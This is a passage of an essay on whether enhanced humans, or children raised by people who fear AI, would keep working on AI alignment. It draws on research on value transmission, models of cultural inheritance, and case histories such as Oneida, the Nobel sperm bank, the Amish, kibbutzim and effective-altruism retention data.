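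Like Yudkowsky and Soares, the essay proposes starting with people who already have good values. It suggests looking for long careers spent helping others, signs of empathy, and friends and relatives who speak well of them. It also proposes enhancing several people together, partly so that no one would develop in a strange direction alone. A reader replied that a record of keeping promises at personal sacrifice may matter more than kindness, especially when the person expected no reward.

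An enhanced person's kindness could change its object. She might start out caring about the people around her, come to care about welfare in general, and then conclude that she could create more of it by replacing existing people with new and happier beings. If she had promised to protect the people now alive, and was someone who kept promises, she would have a reason to stop. The essay replies that a truly kind person would probably not kill anyone for such a purpose, since killing is not kind to most people, but it agrees that a record of commitment is important and concedes that it has no principled way to select for one.

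Another advantage of a promise is that Ellen's friends could check whether she had kept it, even if they could no longer follow her reasoning. But her disposition to keep promises is part of her mind, so an implant could weaken it too. Promises also work better for some things than others. Fernando, a character in Pettigrew's book, wants to sign an irreversible agreement to give part of his pension to charity, because he expects to become less generous when he retires. Ellen could give away her money in the same way, but she can't sign a document that will make her think hard about alignment in ten years.

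The same reader doubts that any formula exists for becoming more capable safely, and suggests changing one small part at a time. An earlier version of the person would examine the new one and could reverse the change, though this would work only if the new version were honest about itself. An emulation could keep an earlier copy of itself to do this. A living woman can't, but she could write down what she cares about, have one treatment at a time, and ask people who know her well to say when she seems different.

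Small steps also have a weakness, because each version may approve of the next while the whole series goes badly wrong. Suppose, using an invented number, that each step keeps 97 percent of what Ellen cares about and nothing lost returns. She would hardly notice any single step, but after 20 of them only about 54 percent would be left. The reader's suggestion partly allows for this, since a much older version could also report its judgment to a more recent one, but the oldest version would be the least able to understand what it was judging.

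The reader also compares self-improvement to staying in love while both partners change. Couples manage this partly by growing together and influencing each other. Ellen would grow without most of the people she was supposed to stay committed to, and would have to keep caring about them when they could no longer help with her work.

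## How much of their outlook do parents pass to their children?

Unlike Ellen, who already has the values that an implant might disturb, Nora had to acquire hers, and she spent eighteen years living with parents who hoped she would adopt theirs. Most children of people who fear AI are still too young to be studied as adults. The nearest parallels are religion and politics, on which researchers have compared parents with their children since the 1960s.

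### Churches, parties and values

In 2019 Pew, an American polling organisation, surveyed teenagers along with one of their parents. Among Protestant parents, 82 percent had a teenager who was also Protestant. The figure was 81 percent for Catholics and 86 percent for parents with no religion. Party loyalties matched about as often, with 81 percent of Republican parents and 89 percent of Democratic parents having a teenager who favoured the same party. These figures include people who only leaned towards a party.

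These teenagers still lived at home, so a better measure for Nora's parents is the retention rate, the share of people who grow up in a group and still belong to it later. According to Pew Research Center's *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (2025), 56 percent of American adults still identify with their childhood religion and 35 percent have left it. The other 9 percent grew up without a religion and still have none. Deseret News (2025) reports that 85 percent of those who switched did so before they were thirty, nearly half of them as children or teenagers. So if Nora still shares her parents' outlook at thirty, she will probably keep it, but at fifteen it is too early to tell.

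The country matters as well. According to The Christian Post, an earlier Pew survey of 36 countries found that half of South Korean adults no longer identified with their childhood religion, compared with 36 percent in the Netherlands, 28 percent in the United States and 21 percent in Brazil. National Catholic Reporter's *Pew study shows people not sticking with faith they were raised in* explains that this survey ignored moves within the same faith, which is probably why the American figure is lower than 35 percent. South Korean children grew up in a country that was changing faster than Brazil, and their parents are presumably not much worse at teaching religion than Brazilian parents.

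The best evidence on politics comes from an American study that began in 1965. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi interviewed 1,669 pupils in their last year of school, and many of their parents. On a scale where 0 means no resemblance and 1 means a perfect match, the resemblance between parents and children was 0.47 for which party they supported, 0.34 for whether the government should integrate schools, 0.29 for whether schools should hold prayers, and only 0.05 for whether people should be free to make speeches against religion.

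A 2009 study by Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers used later interviews with the same pupils and with the pupils' own children. As parents, those pupils passed on their politics about as well as their own parents had. In both generations, children resembled their parents most on subjects that were concrete, stirred strong feelings and came up often. Parties are easier to discuss in this way because they have names, candidates and elections every few years, whereas a family may never talk about a principle such as free speech.

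As with political principles, parents and children are less alike in their general values than in the party they support. Psychologists often measure these values with questionnaires designed by Shalom Schwartz, which ask, for example, how much you are like someone who thinks it is important to be rich, or to help the people around them. The answers give scores for ten values, including power, benevolence and tradition. For most of these, the correlation between parents' and teenagers' scores is usually only about 0.1 to 0.3. It is often higher for tradition, the value closest to religion.

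Parents can succeed in passing on honesty, which they care about more than passing on a political party, even when the correlation for values is low. A correlation only measures whether differences between parents reappear as differences between children. If every parent taught kindness equally well, all the children would be kind and there would be no correlation. Nearly all parents try to teach the ordinary human concern that Nora's parents most want her to have, so we can infer little from the low figures about her chances of acquiring it. Questionnaires about values are also imprecise, which lowers the correlations further.

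The low figures are more relevant to what is unusual about her parents. Belonging to their movement is like belonging to a church, since it has a name, meetings and friends. Their judgment that AI deserves more effort than malaria is closer to an opinion on school prayer. Nora could therefore stay in the movement without sharing that judgment. At thirty she might still call herself one of the people who worry about AI and socialize with them, but not plan to work on it herself.

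### Separating upbringing from genes

Parents also give their children genes, so a devout mother with a devout daughter may not have taught her to be devout. Twins offer one way to tell. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds usually share a home. If identical twins resemble each other more, the simplest estimate is

genetic share = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

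shared environment = identical correlation − genetic share

Suppose, with invented numbers, that identical twins correlate at 0.6 on some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.4. The genetic share is then 0.4 and the shared environment 0.2. The remaining 0.4 comes from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error. This calculation understates the genetic share if the parents resemble each other genetically, because fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant variants. The shared environment includes the twins' school, town and influence on each other, as well as their parents.

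In 2005 Laura Koenig and colleagues asked 273 pairs of male twins in their early thirties how religious they were now and how religious they had been while growing up. Genes accounted for 12 percent of the differences in religiousness in childhood, and the environment the twins shared accounted for 56 percent. In adulthood the figures were 44 and 18 percent. The men reported their childhood religiousness from memory, and twins from the same home may have similar memories. But Koenig and colleagues later followed younger twins out of adolescence and found the same trend.

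*Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) reports an even sharper change in political attitudes. Between the ages of 9 and 17, the influence of the shared family environment grew markedly, and genes had no detectable influence. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among those who had left their parents' home, and it remained stable through the rest of adult life. A plausible explanation is that teenagers hear mostly their parents' politics, while adults who have moved away can choose friends and newspapers that suit their temperament.

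A later German study did not find this change. In *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, Christian Kandler, Jana Instinske and Edward Bell compared 1,440 families whose twins were on average 15, 21 or 27 years old. They had expected genes to matter more in the older groups, but the genetic influence hardly differed. The influence of the environment that only the twins shared did seem to grow with age, at least for authoritarianism. Petrova (2026) explains in *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences* that twins may start to discuss politics with each other and with the same friends once they can vote. The German study casts doubt on Hatemi's result but does not overturn it, because it compared different people at each age and even 1,440 families may have been too few to detect a modest change.

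In the German families, the two attitudes spread very differently. Authoritarianism, a preference for obedience and convention, passed from parents to children through both genes and upbringing. The home played a negligible role in social dominance orientation, which combines a wish for some groups to rank above others with a belief that one's own group is superior. Much depended instead on experiences that people did not share with their family. Kandler, Instinske and Bell suggest that this is because obedience matters in running a household, while rivalry between groups mostly happens outside it. Nora's parents would be most appalled if she came to feel that people of ordinary ability hardly count. That feeling is close to social dominance, so her experiences among her very able friends may matter more than anything she heard at home.

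Adoption allows a more direct test of upbringing. Adopted children share their parents' home but not their genes, so if they grow up to resemble their parents, the home is the likely cause, unless the agency placed children with parents similar to them. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues (2021) studied 394 adoptive and biological families with children over thirty, from the same Minnesota project that later supplied the sibling comparisons of IQ and politics. For most of the seven attitudes they measured, parents had influenced their children through both genes and upbringing. Genes mattered most for religiousness and social liberalism, while upbringing mattered most for egalitarianism and for whether people placed themselves on the left or the right.

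Adopted people in their thirties still take after their parents, even though the effect of the shared environment seems to fade once children leave home. These findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. Twin studies measure why siblings resemble each other, but parents can influence two siblings in different ways. The results also depend on which attitude is measured. Koenig measured how religious people were, one of the attitudes for which Willoughby and colleagues also found genes most important.

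Children seem to get a label such as Catholic or Republican more from their upbringing than from their genes, but the reverse seems true of their general outlook. In a 2005 twin study by John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing, genes accounted for 14 percent of the differences in party affiliation and the shared environment for 41 percent. For an index of opinions on 28 subjects, genes accounted for 43 percent and the shared environment for 22 percent.

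Embryo selection doesn't remove the genetic part, since Nora still got all her genes from her parents. If her mother's willingness to take strange arguments seriously is partly genetic, Nora has a fair chance of sharing it even if she forgets every conversation they had. But that willingness could also lead her to a different strange argument, and she would have to learn the specific claim that AI is likely to kill everyone from something a person said or wrote.

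### What makes a child more likely to follow

A child can fail to adopt her parents' views either because she does not know them or because she knows them and does not want to follow them. Peter Hatemi and Christopher Ojeda studied these two steps separately and concluded, as PsyPost reports, that most parents do not successfully pass on their political values. This finding and the Pew survey, in which more than 80 percent of teenagers matched their parents' party, can both be true. Pew counted teenagers who only leaned towards a party, which left two possible answers, so a teenager would often match by chance. It is also possible for most children to succeed at each step but fewer than half to complete both. To use invented numbers, if 70 percent of children know their parents' view and 70 percent of those adopt it, only 49 percent have taken it from their parents.

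According to Hatemi and Ojeda, the conditions that help children learn what their parents believe differ from those that encourage children to adopt those beliefs. Children in homes where people talked a lot about politics had a more accurate idea of their parents' beliefs but were no more inclined to adopt them. Closeness to their parents and the strength of the parents' convictions made children more inclined to adopt the beliefs, but no better informed about them. Education did not affect whether children knew their parents' party, but it seemed to make them more likely to reject the party they thought their parents supported.

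Nora has heard about AI at dinner since she was four, so she passes the first step easily. Whether she passes the second depends a good deal on whether she likes her parents. Her doctorate makes her harder for them to persuade, and would do so equally if they had taught her that AI was safe.

Other studies find that warmth helps parents pass on their outlook. Vern Bengtson and colleagues followed Californian families for more than three decades and found that children who felt close to their parents, especially their fathers, more often kept the family's religion. *One way or another…or both*, a study of how parents pass tolerant attitudes to teenagers, found that family relationships and the father's characteristics could strengthen this transmission, while the child's sex made no difference. *Pew report reveals why some Americans, including Catholics, leave their childhood faith*, an article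 in The Dialog, reports that Pew's survey linked staying in a childhood faith to positive experiences of religion in childhood.

Some of the cause and effect could be reversed, because leaving a religion may change how people remember their upbringing. A daughter who has left the church may argue with her father about it every Christmas and then tell a researcher that they were never close. People who have left may also remember their childhood services as duller than they seemed at the time.

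Parents are also more likely to pass on their outlook if they agree with each other. In 2005, David Voas and Alasdair Crockett looked at churchgoing in Britain. When both parents attended regularly, about half of the children did so as adults, and when only one attended, about a quarter did. When neither did, hardly any children started. Parents who agree teach their children more consistently, but they may also both carry genes for devoutness, so upbringing may not explain the whole difference. Nora's parents agree about AI, and this may be their greatest advantage. If she marries someone who isn't interested in AI, her own children will have only one parent to learn about it from.

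Jennings, Stoker and Bowers found that parents who often discussed politics were more likely to pass on their views, as long as those views stayed consistent over the years. Using data from the same families, Elias Dinas later showed that children of very political parents were more likely to take on their parents' party early, but also more likely to abandon it once they left home. They had learned to care about politics, so they paid attention to new events and new people, and some changed their minds. Nora's parents may face the same difficulty, because the more seriously they teach her to take the question of AI, the more likely she is to read what the critics say.

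The last condition is a community that agrees with the parents. In a 1997 paper, Jonathan Kelley and Nan Dirk De Graaf compared religious belief in 15 countries. In devout countries, even people from fairly secular homes tended to become believers, and the country affected people's beliefs more than their parents did. In secular countries, children seldom picked up belief outside the home, so it depended mostly on the family. Few of Nora's neighbours share her parents' view, so, like a child of devout parents in a secular country, she may not pick it up from anyone else.

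### A model of inheritance over several generations

In 1981 the geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published a mathematical theory of how culture spreads. They called learning from parents vertical transmission, learning from peers horizontal, and learning from other adults oblique. Around 2000 the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier built on this theory to try to explain why minorities in the United States keep their religions and customs for so long.

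In the simplest version of their model, a child takes the parents' trait with probability d. Otherwise she copies somebody at random from the whole population, where a share p has the trait. She can therefore end up with her parents' trait in two ways, and her chance of having it is

d + (1 − d)p

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a thousand believes AI is likely to kill everyone (p = 0.001) and that d is 0.5. The chance that a believer's child also believes it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 50 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the parents, because a child who copies a stranger almost never picks a believer.

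The same thing happens in the next generation. If d is the same for believers and for everyone else, the chance that a descendant n generations later has the trait is

p + (1 − p)dⁿ

For grandchildren, n is 2 and the chance is about 25 percent. After ten generations it is about 0.2 percent, hardly more than for a stranger. The table uses other invented inputs:

| d | Share of the population with the trait | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
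|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 30 in 100 | 65% | 48% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 30 in 100 | 86% | 75% | 66% |

A value of 0.5 for d is not absurd. In the model, d is the difference in the probability of having a trait between children of people with the trait and other children. This difference was a little under 0.5 for regular churchgoing in Britain and about 0.7 for political party among American teenagers, though the teenagers had not yet left home. Both figures include whatever the parents passed on through their genes.

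In the model, a belief can survive even if half of believers' children abandon it, because other children pick it up. Suppose a million people, 1,000 of them believers, each leave one child. About 500 of the believers' children keep the belief. Half of the other 999,000 children copy someone at random, and one in a thousand of those copies a believer, which adds about 500 new believers. The total is still 1,000, but half of them come from families that never held the belief before. In the next generation, only about 250 of the 1,000 believers will be grandchildren of the original believers.

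A movement that only counted its members could miss this change, since it could have 1,000 members in both 2026 and 2082 even though three quarters of the founders' grandchildren had left. For most movements this would not matter, because a recruit is as good as a founder's grandchild. It does matter if only the founders enhanced their children, because the movement has then replaced most of its enhanced members with people of ordinary ability. If everyone has access to enhancement, as Benson-Tilsen wants, the recruits will be enhanced too and the movement will lose much less.

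Bisin and Verdier then let parents choose how hard they try to pass on their values. Parents in the model judge a child's life by their own values, so they want the child to share them, but teaching them takes time and money. A Catholic mother in a Catholic town can rely on her neighbours for much of this teaching. In a Protestant town, she has to find a Catholic school and Catholic friends for her children. So d tends to rise as p falls, which helps small groups survive. By this reasoning, people who fear AI will try hardest while they are few. If half the country came to agree with them, they might stop explaining the danger to their children.

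### What the model leaves out

One assumption is plainly wrong for religion. When d is the same for everyone, the model predicts that as many people will join a group as leave it. But Pew Research Center found that for every American who grew up without a religion and now has one, 5.9 have left their childhood religion and now have none. Either parents without a religion pass on their position more reliably, or people who copy strangers prefer to copy the ones who aren't religious. If only d differs, the population share changes in each generation by

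p(1 − p)(d of the group − d of everyone else)

If believers have a d of 0.5 and everyone else has a d of 0.6 (invented numbers), the believers' share falls by about a tenth each generation, from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.9 in 1,000 in the first. The founders' descendants lose the belief about as fast as before, but outsiders who adopt it no longer make up the whole loss.

The model also covers only children with one parent or with two who agree. If believers are one in a thousand people, most will marry non-believers unless they meet their partners through the movement. If d then halves to 0.25 in both generations, roughly as transmission halved among British churchgoers, the believers' grandchildren have about a 6 percent chance of believing instead of 25 percent.

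Real people can also change their minds more than once. A woman may leave her parents' movement at twenty-two and return at forty, when she has children. A twin study described by PsyPost followed people's social and economic views over ten years and found that both genes and environment kept views stable, while changes came mostly from the environment. Children can also influence their parents, and Nora might talk hers out of their fear before they have finished passing it on.

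A more serious omission is that nobody in the model has a reason for anything. A true belief and a false one spread equally well. Suppose that some children who do not take their parents' view look at the evidence instead of copying a stranger, and that the evidence convinces a share c of all those who did not take the view from their parents. A believer's child then has a chance of

d + (1 − d)(c + (1 − c)p)

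With d at 0.5 and an invented c of 0.2, this is about 60 percent. Benson-Tilsen expects able people to see the danger for themselves, so in effect he hopes that enhancement makes c large. If it does, enhanced children from indifferent families will be convinced too, and it will matter much less who raised them. But if the evidence is against the parents' view, it will persuade some of the children who had adopted that view to drop it, and the true chance will be below 50 percent.

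People copy friends, teachers and anyone they admire, rather than strangers at random, and parents have some say in whom a child meets. Suppose Nora grows up where 80 percent of the people she might copy believe that AI is dangerous. Her chance of believing it is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90 percent, even though her parents are no more persuasive than before and the belief is still rare nationally. But if she leaves for university before she has made up her mind, most of the people she might copy will never have thought about the subject, and her chance falls back towards 50 percent.

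## What became of children bred or raised for a cause

The closest historical parallel to a movement that tries to produce its own successors is a religious community in New York State. In the 1860s it sent several of its young men to Yale, and some came home doubting its faith. A few years later it began to breed children for their spiritual quality.

### The Oneida Community

John Humphrey Noyes believed that Christ had already returned in AD 70 and that people could therefore live without sin. His followers settled at Oneida in 1848 and numbered nearly 300 by 1866. They owned everything in common and practiced what they called complex marriage, in which every man counted as the husband of every woman. For twenty years they mostly avoided having children.

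Noyes wanted to fill the Kingdom of Heaven on Earth with spiritually advanced people. *Stirpiculture* (Prince, 2017) reports that he thought parents could pass on the spiritual and intellectual progress they had made in their lives, so a devout couple should have devout children. In 1869, 38 young men and 53 young women volunteered in writing for the experiment. The women promised to become "martyrs to science" if necessary, and to give up motherhood if Noyes judged them unfit for it.

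About a hundred people took part, and 81 of them became the parents of 58 living children. Noyes fathered nine. Two of the children later described the programme to a eugenics congress. According to their paper, Noyes and Noyes (1923), *The Oneida Community Experiment*, the leaders looked for spiritual, intellectual, moral and physical quality, in that order.

Oneida selected parents only loosely. For fifteen months in 1875 and 1876, a committee of twelve considered 51 applications from would-be parents and vetoed only nine. Noyes and Noyes think the committee itself proposed the match in only about a quarter of births. The founder's son, Theodore Noyes, a doctor, led the committee and cared more about health than about faith. Children also don't inherit their parents' religious progress, though they may inherit some of the temperament behind it. The programme can't have changed the children's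 genes much, so Oneida is mainly evidence about upbringing.

When a baby was nine months old, its mother began to hand it over during the day, and from eighteen months it lived entirely in the Children's House. Parents saw their children only briefly, because the members disapproved of special attachments, which they called "stickiness". Bengtson found that closeness helps parents pass on their religion, so this separation may have made the children less likely to keep the community's beliefs.

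### How Oneida lost its faith

The doubting began with an older group, most of whom had grown up in the Community or joined it with their parents. The eldest of the bred children were only about ten when the programme ended in 1879. The elders had encouraged those in the older group who liked science to study at Yale. But Yale had changed since Noyes was there, and by the 1860s it taught science as a separate discipline with its own standards of evidence. Theodore came home with a medical degree, and by 1877 he no longer believed that Christ was divine.

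Noyes had never tried to shelter his son Theodore. Prince describes an 1864 meeting where Noyes said that sect leaders usually become rigid and leave new ideas to the lesser members. He promised that at Oneida he would be the heretic himself. The Community subscribed to scientific journals, and Theodore turned the old ice house into a chemistry laboratory. Noyes was certain that science and religion would agree. He had taught his son to respect evidence, and this led Theodore away from his father's conclusions. Nora might similarly reason exactly as her parents taught her and still choose to work on malaria.

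In May 1877 Noyes made Theodore leader of the Community, although many members objected. Harriet Worden, who had borne Noyes a son in the programme, had written in her diary that she recoiled from having a leader "who has not found God". Theodore lasted eight months and concentrated on the Community's businesses. By 1878 Theodore, who had run the breeding committee, no longer claimed that its results were special. He wrote in a report on the children's health that year that ordinary people would have similar children if they took a little care over who had them.

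Theodore's education at Yale explains his case well enough, but most members had not studied there, and many had grievances about sex and marriage. The committee refused to let Victor Hawley and Mary Jones have a child because it thought her sickly and too inclined to form a special love for a baby. She later had a stillborn child by another man, and in 1877 she and Hawley left for good. When the Community gave up complex marriage, 38 couples married within four months.

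Outside the Community, John Mears, a professor at nearby Hamilton College, led a campaign of clergymen against its sexual practices. In June 1879 Noyes fled to Canada to avoid arrest; the charge was statutory rape, according to Patheos' *The Oneida Community*. The members abandoned complex marriage two months later, and in January 1881 they turned the Community into a joint-stock company.

These causes probably strengthened one another. Members let Noyes decide who could have children with whom because they believed God had chosen him. Once they doubted that, his rules looked like one old man's preferences. Mears seems to have determined when the Community ended, but the young men had begun to lose their faith years before he forced Noyes out, so the Community would probably have changed a great deal without him. The anthropologist Anita Newcomb McGee, who wrote about Oneida in 1891, blamed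 the breeding programme itself, because it paired men and women for months at a time and, she thought, gave them a taste for monogamy.

The bred children therefore grew up mostly in ordinary families, and little evidence survives of what they came to believe. Noyes and Noyes report that only six of the 58 had died by 1921, compared with the 45 expected from the national death rates of 1870, but they don't say whether any were still religious. Klee (2021), in *The Oneida Community*, notes that John Humphrey Noyes supervised most of what the Community published and that its newspapers portrayed it favourably to the public. Prince adds that the company later burned a truckload of old records.

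The best-known of the children is Harriet Worden's son, Pierrepont Noyes. He made the company very successful, but according to Patheos he had no interest in his father's religious mission. The elder Noyes had also hoped that the bred children would marry one another and continue the breed. Of the 55 who lived long enough to marry, 18 married within the group, 32 married outsiders and five stayed single. Eighteen is far more than chance would produce, though people who grow up together may marry for reasons unrelated to a breeding programme.

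Noyes's cause collapsed before the children he bred for it were old enough to accept or reject it. Any plan that relies on children can fail this way, because its sponsors have to stay united and keep their beliefs for about 25 years. Nora's parents, for example, might separate, or change their minds about AI when she is nine.

### The Repository for Germinal Choice

Oneida gave its children an intensive upbringing after very little genetic selection. Robert Graham, an American businessman who had made a fortune from shatterproof lenses, relied on genetic selection rather than upbringing. He believed the human gene pool was getting worse, and in 1979 he opened a sperm bank in California to spread the genes of brilliant men.

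The idea owed much to H. J. Muller, an American geneticist who won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. Muller had proposed something similar in the 1930s, but he wanted donors who were warm and cooperative as well as highly intelligent. He also wanted to store each donor's sperm until long after the donor had died, so that people could judge the man's whole life before using it. He and Graham planned a bank together in the 1960s but fell out because Graham was willing to select for intellect alone. After Muller died, Graham named the bank after him, which annoyed Muller's widow.

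Muller's choices show how hard it is to select for character. In *Out of the Night* (1935) he predicted that women in an enlightened society would be proud to bear a child of Lenin or Darwin. He was living in the Soviet Union at the time and admired it. He left in 1937, after the authorities had turned against geneticists, when a child conceived on the book's advice would still have been too young for school. He later dropped Lenin from his list of ideal fathers.

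Graham's donors included three Nobel laureates, according to Smithsonian Magazine, though none of them seems to have fathered a child through the bank. Most donors were less famous scientists, and later some were athletes. CNN (2014) reports that customers chose from sheets listing each man's IQ and academic achievements. The Repository produced more than 200 children before it closed in 1999.

Graham hoped the children would grow up to benefit everybody else, but he did almost nothing to bring this about. He did not start a school or a community for them. The parents mostly wanted healthy, clever children and raised them as they liked. Most enhanced children would probably grow up the same way if enhancement were open to everyone.

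In 2001 the journalist David Plotz appealed in the online magazine Slate for help finding out what had happened to the children. The first replies came from two donors, four mothers and a possible hoaxer. He eventually learned about roughly thirty of the children. In an article quoted by IFLScience's *What happened to the children of the Nobel sperm bank*, Plotz describes their abilities as a bell curve shifted slightly above the average. A few were brilliant, most were very good students and some were mediocre. The mothers may account for part of that shift, since women who chose a genius sperm bank probably also bought a lot of books.

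Nobody asked the children systematically about their values. The most famous, Doron Blake, had a very high IQ and had appeared in the press since he was a baby. As a young man he told interviewers that a high IQ did not make anyone good or happy, and that he would rather be a teacher than a scientist. Slate also describes a boy it calls Jon, whose mother told him when he was sixteen that his father was a Repository donor. He had not heard of the project before then, so he could hardly have grown up loyal to it.

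The children Plotz traced were not typical of the whole group. Parents who had kept the secret from their children, or were ashamed of what they had done, had strong reasons not to answer him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a quarter of all the children despised Graham's ideas, but their families were half as likely to reply as the others. Plotz would then have found that only one in seven felt this way. A child desperate to find his father might be more likely to reply, which would bias the sample in a different way.

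### The Amish and the kibbutzim

Some groups have kept nearly all their children as members without choosing anyone's genes. The Amish are Protestants, mostly in the United States, who do without cars and mains electricity for religious reasons. Amish children leave school at about fourteen, and as young adults they decide whether to join the church.

Greksa (2002) studied a large Amish settlement in Geauga County, Ohio. About 30 percent of the children born around 1928 left the church as adults, compared with only about 5 percent of those born around 1967. Over the same period most of the men had stopped farming and taken jobs for wages, so working in the modern economy didn't draw their children away. Schooling may be part of the explanation, since many older Amish people had gone to public schools, and from the 1950s the Amish increasingly built their own.

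*The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* compares three Amish groups in Ohio in 2005. The strictest group kept 97 percent of its children, the Old Order 86 percent, and the more relaxed New Order 60 percent. Donald Kraybill, a sociologist who studies the Amish, says in *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, a news story reposted by MAP Ministry, that the strictest groups live in more secluded places, where the outside world can seem distant and frightening. The children of relaxed families already live much like their neighbours, so leaving is a smaller step for them.

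Strictness may do less to keep children in the group than these figures suggest. A couple who find the strictest group unbearable can move to a more relaxed one and raise their children there. The strictest group is then left with the most committed parents, whose children would be more likely to stay under any rules.

The Amish also give young people good reasons to stay. Ericksen (1980) describes parents who teach their children a trade and help them set up a home when they marry. Someone who leaves loses this help and has to find work with only eight years of schooling. If she leaves after baptism, her family may also have to shun her.

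The kibbutzim, Israeli collective settlements, have had much more trouble keeping their young people. Jewish pioneers founded the first one in 1910. Members shared their property, received equal pay and wanted their children to grow up cooperative. *The Kibbutz* (Blasi, 1977) describes a school system that taught cooperation partly through communal work. For decades most kibbutz children also slept in communal houses, as at Oneida.

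Unlike the Amish, the kibbutzim gave their children plenty of schooling. *Kibbutz Education* reports that they spent about $500 a year more on each high school student than a city family did. They were also open about other ways of life. In *Lessons from the Kibbutz as a Real Utopia*, Leviatan describes the ideal that members should know about these alternatives and be free to leave whenever they like.

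Young people left the kibbutzim in large numbers after a financial crisis in the late 1980s, according to Al-Monitor (2015). For *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (2004), the economist Ran Abramitzky matched people's records in the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995, and found that those who moved to the city had better earning prospects than those who stayed. In *The Limits of Equality* (2007), he found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave, but that fewer people left the richer kibbutzim. Members gave their assets to the kibbutz when they joined, and Jewish Virtual Library's *Kibbutz Movement* explains that anyone who left took only personal belongings and a cash grant. People therefore lost more by leaving a richer kibbutz.

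Abramitzky's results matter to sponsors of enhancement because the people who could earn most elsewhere lose the most money under equal pay. Suppose an alignment group pays all its researchers the same modest salary, and 20 out of 100 leave for AI companies. Nora would be among the first to get an offer. If those 20 were the ablest, the group could lose half of its important work while keeping 80 percent of its people (invented numbers again).

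The kibbutzim later recovered by changing. JTA's *Israel at 50 vastly different kibbutzim struggle to hold on to youth* (1999) reports that about 30 percent of them paid members according to their jobs by 1999. The Forward's *Kibbutz Culture Changes* reports that their population grew from about 115,700 in 2001 to 155,455 a little over a decade later. Many of the new residents had grown up on a kibbutz, left, and returned with small children because they missed the community. They had kept some of their parents' ideals, but many returned to a kibbutz that had given up equal pay. The movement succeeded if judged by its population, but some of its founders would have considered the changes a surrender.

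### Can a group keep its children and let them think freely?

The groups that raised their own children differed in several ways at once:

| | Oneida | Amish | Kibbutzim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Science at home, Yale for some | To about age fourteen, mostly in their own schools | Full and generous |
| Contact with outside ideas | Wide, through newspapers and university | Limited, especially in the strictest groups | Wide |
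| Cost of leaving | Loss of home and livelihood | Loss of community and sometimes family, with little schooling to fall back on | Loss of a share in the property, but with an education that city employers wanted |
| Outcome | The young lost their faith and the Community dissolved | Most children stay | Many left, and some returned after the rules changed |

Nora's parents could not copy the Amish, even if they were willing to limit her future so severely, because a girl who leaves school at fourteen is unlikely to become an alignment researcher. If she grows up without meeting anyone who disagrees with her parents, she also won't know which of their arguments are weak.

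Parents who want their children to stay in a movement could copy the help that Amish parents give, because finding a daughter work and a home near her family doesn't hide any arguments from her. But even this kind of help can discourage honesty. Suppose Nora works for an alignment group, rents a room from its director and has no friends outside the movement. If she decided AI was safe, she might lose her job, her home and her friends in the same week, which gives her a strong motive not to reach that conclusion. Her parents could reasonably try to keep her close to the movement as long as she could say publicly that it was wrong and still have somewhere to live.

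### How much can so few cases show?

These groups are not a random sample. Writers remember Oneida because its customs were shocking and its company became famous for cutlery, and sociologists study the Amish partly because they have lasted. Communes that broke up after a year never raised a second generation to study. Nora's parents could therefore learn very little about her chances from an average of the famous cases.

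The three groups differ in schooling, isolation and how hard it was to leave, so it is also impossible to say how much each of these matters. The cases are more useful as evidence against sweeping claims. Oneida counts against the claim that an intensive upbringing guarantees loyalty, and Geauga County against the claim that modern life always draws people away.

None of these groups both selected children for intelligence and raised them for a cause, as sponsors of enhancement would. Graham selected for intelligence but did not raise the children for his cause. The Amish and the kibbutzim did the reverse, and Oneida barely selected at all. Nobody has yet observed a large group of children who were much more intelligent than their parents and were raised to continue their parents' work.

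### Movements that people join as adults

Sponsors might do better to recruit enhanced adults than to raise enhanced children. The closest comparison is effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many of its members work on AI risk, and it has tried to measure how many people leave.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated in its analysis of the movement's 2018 survey that about 60 percent of people were still involved after four or five years. It got this figure by comparing how many people in successive surveys said they had joined in a given year. When it instead looked for the same email addresses in later surveys, it found only about 16 percent of them. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because people change their email addresses. But it could be too high, since people who misremember when they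 joined can be counted in place of those who have left.

*Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* (2021) gives more recent figures from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and other projects for the movement. Between 50 and 70 percent of the people who took part in its projects in 2020 had taken part again by the 2021 count. This count also relied mostly on email addresses. A more careful check of people at one conference who worked for effective altruist organisations found that 95.3 percent were still involved.

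The figures are hard to compare because they cover different lengths of time. If 95.3 percent of a group stays each year, about 79 percent (0.953⁵) remains after five years and about 30 percent after 25. If only 50 to 70 percent stays each year, between 3 and 17 percent remains after five years, which is about what Rethink Priorities found when it used emails. These calculations assume that people leave at a constant rate. Those who have stayed for ten years are probably less likely to leave than newcomers, so the 25-year figure may be too low.

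*More empirical data on value drift* also finds that the most committed people drop out less. The review counts someone as a dropout only if they have both left the community and stopped doing the kind of work it considers most valuable. By this definition, Nora would not be a dropout if she avoided everyone in the movement but still worked on alignment, or if she kept going to conferences but did no useful work.

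The figure for employees is encouraging, but the movement pays them, and they had already committed themselves to it. All the figures also predate November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, who had been one of the movement's largest donors, was later convicted of fraud. Some people left the movement in disgust, so rates from 2021 may not apply to later years.

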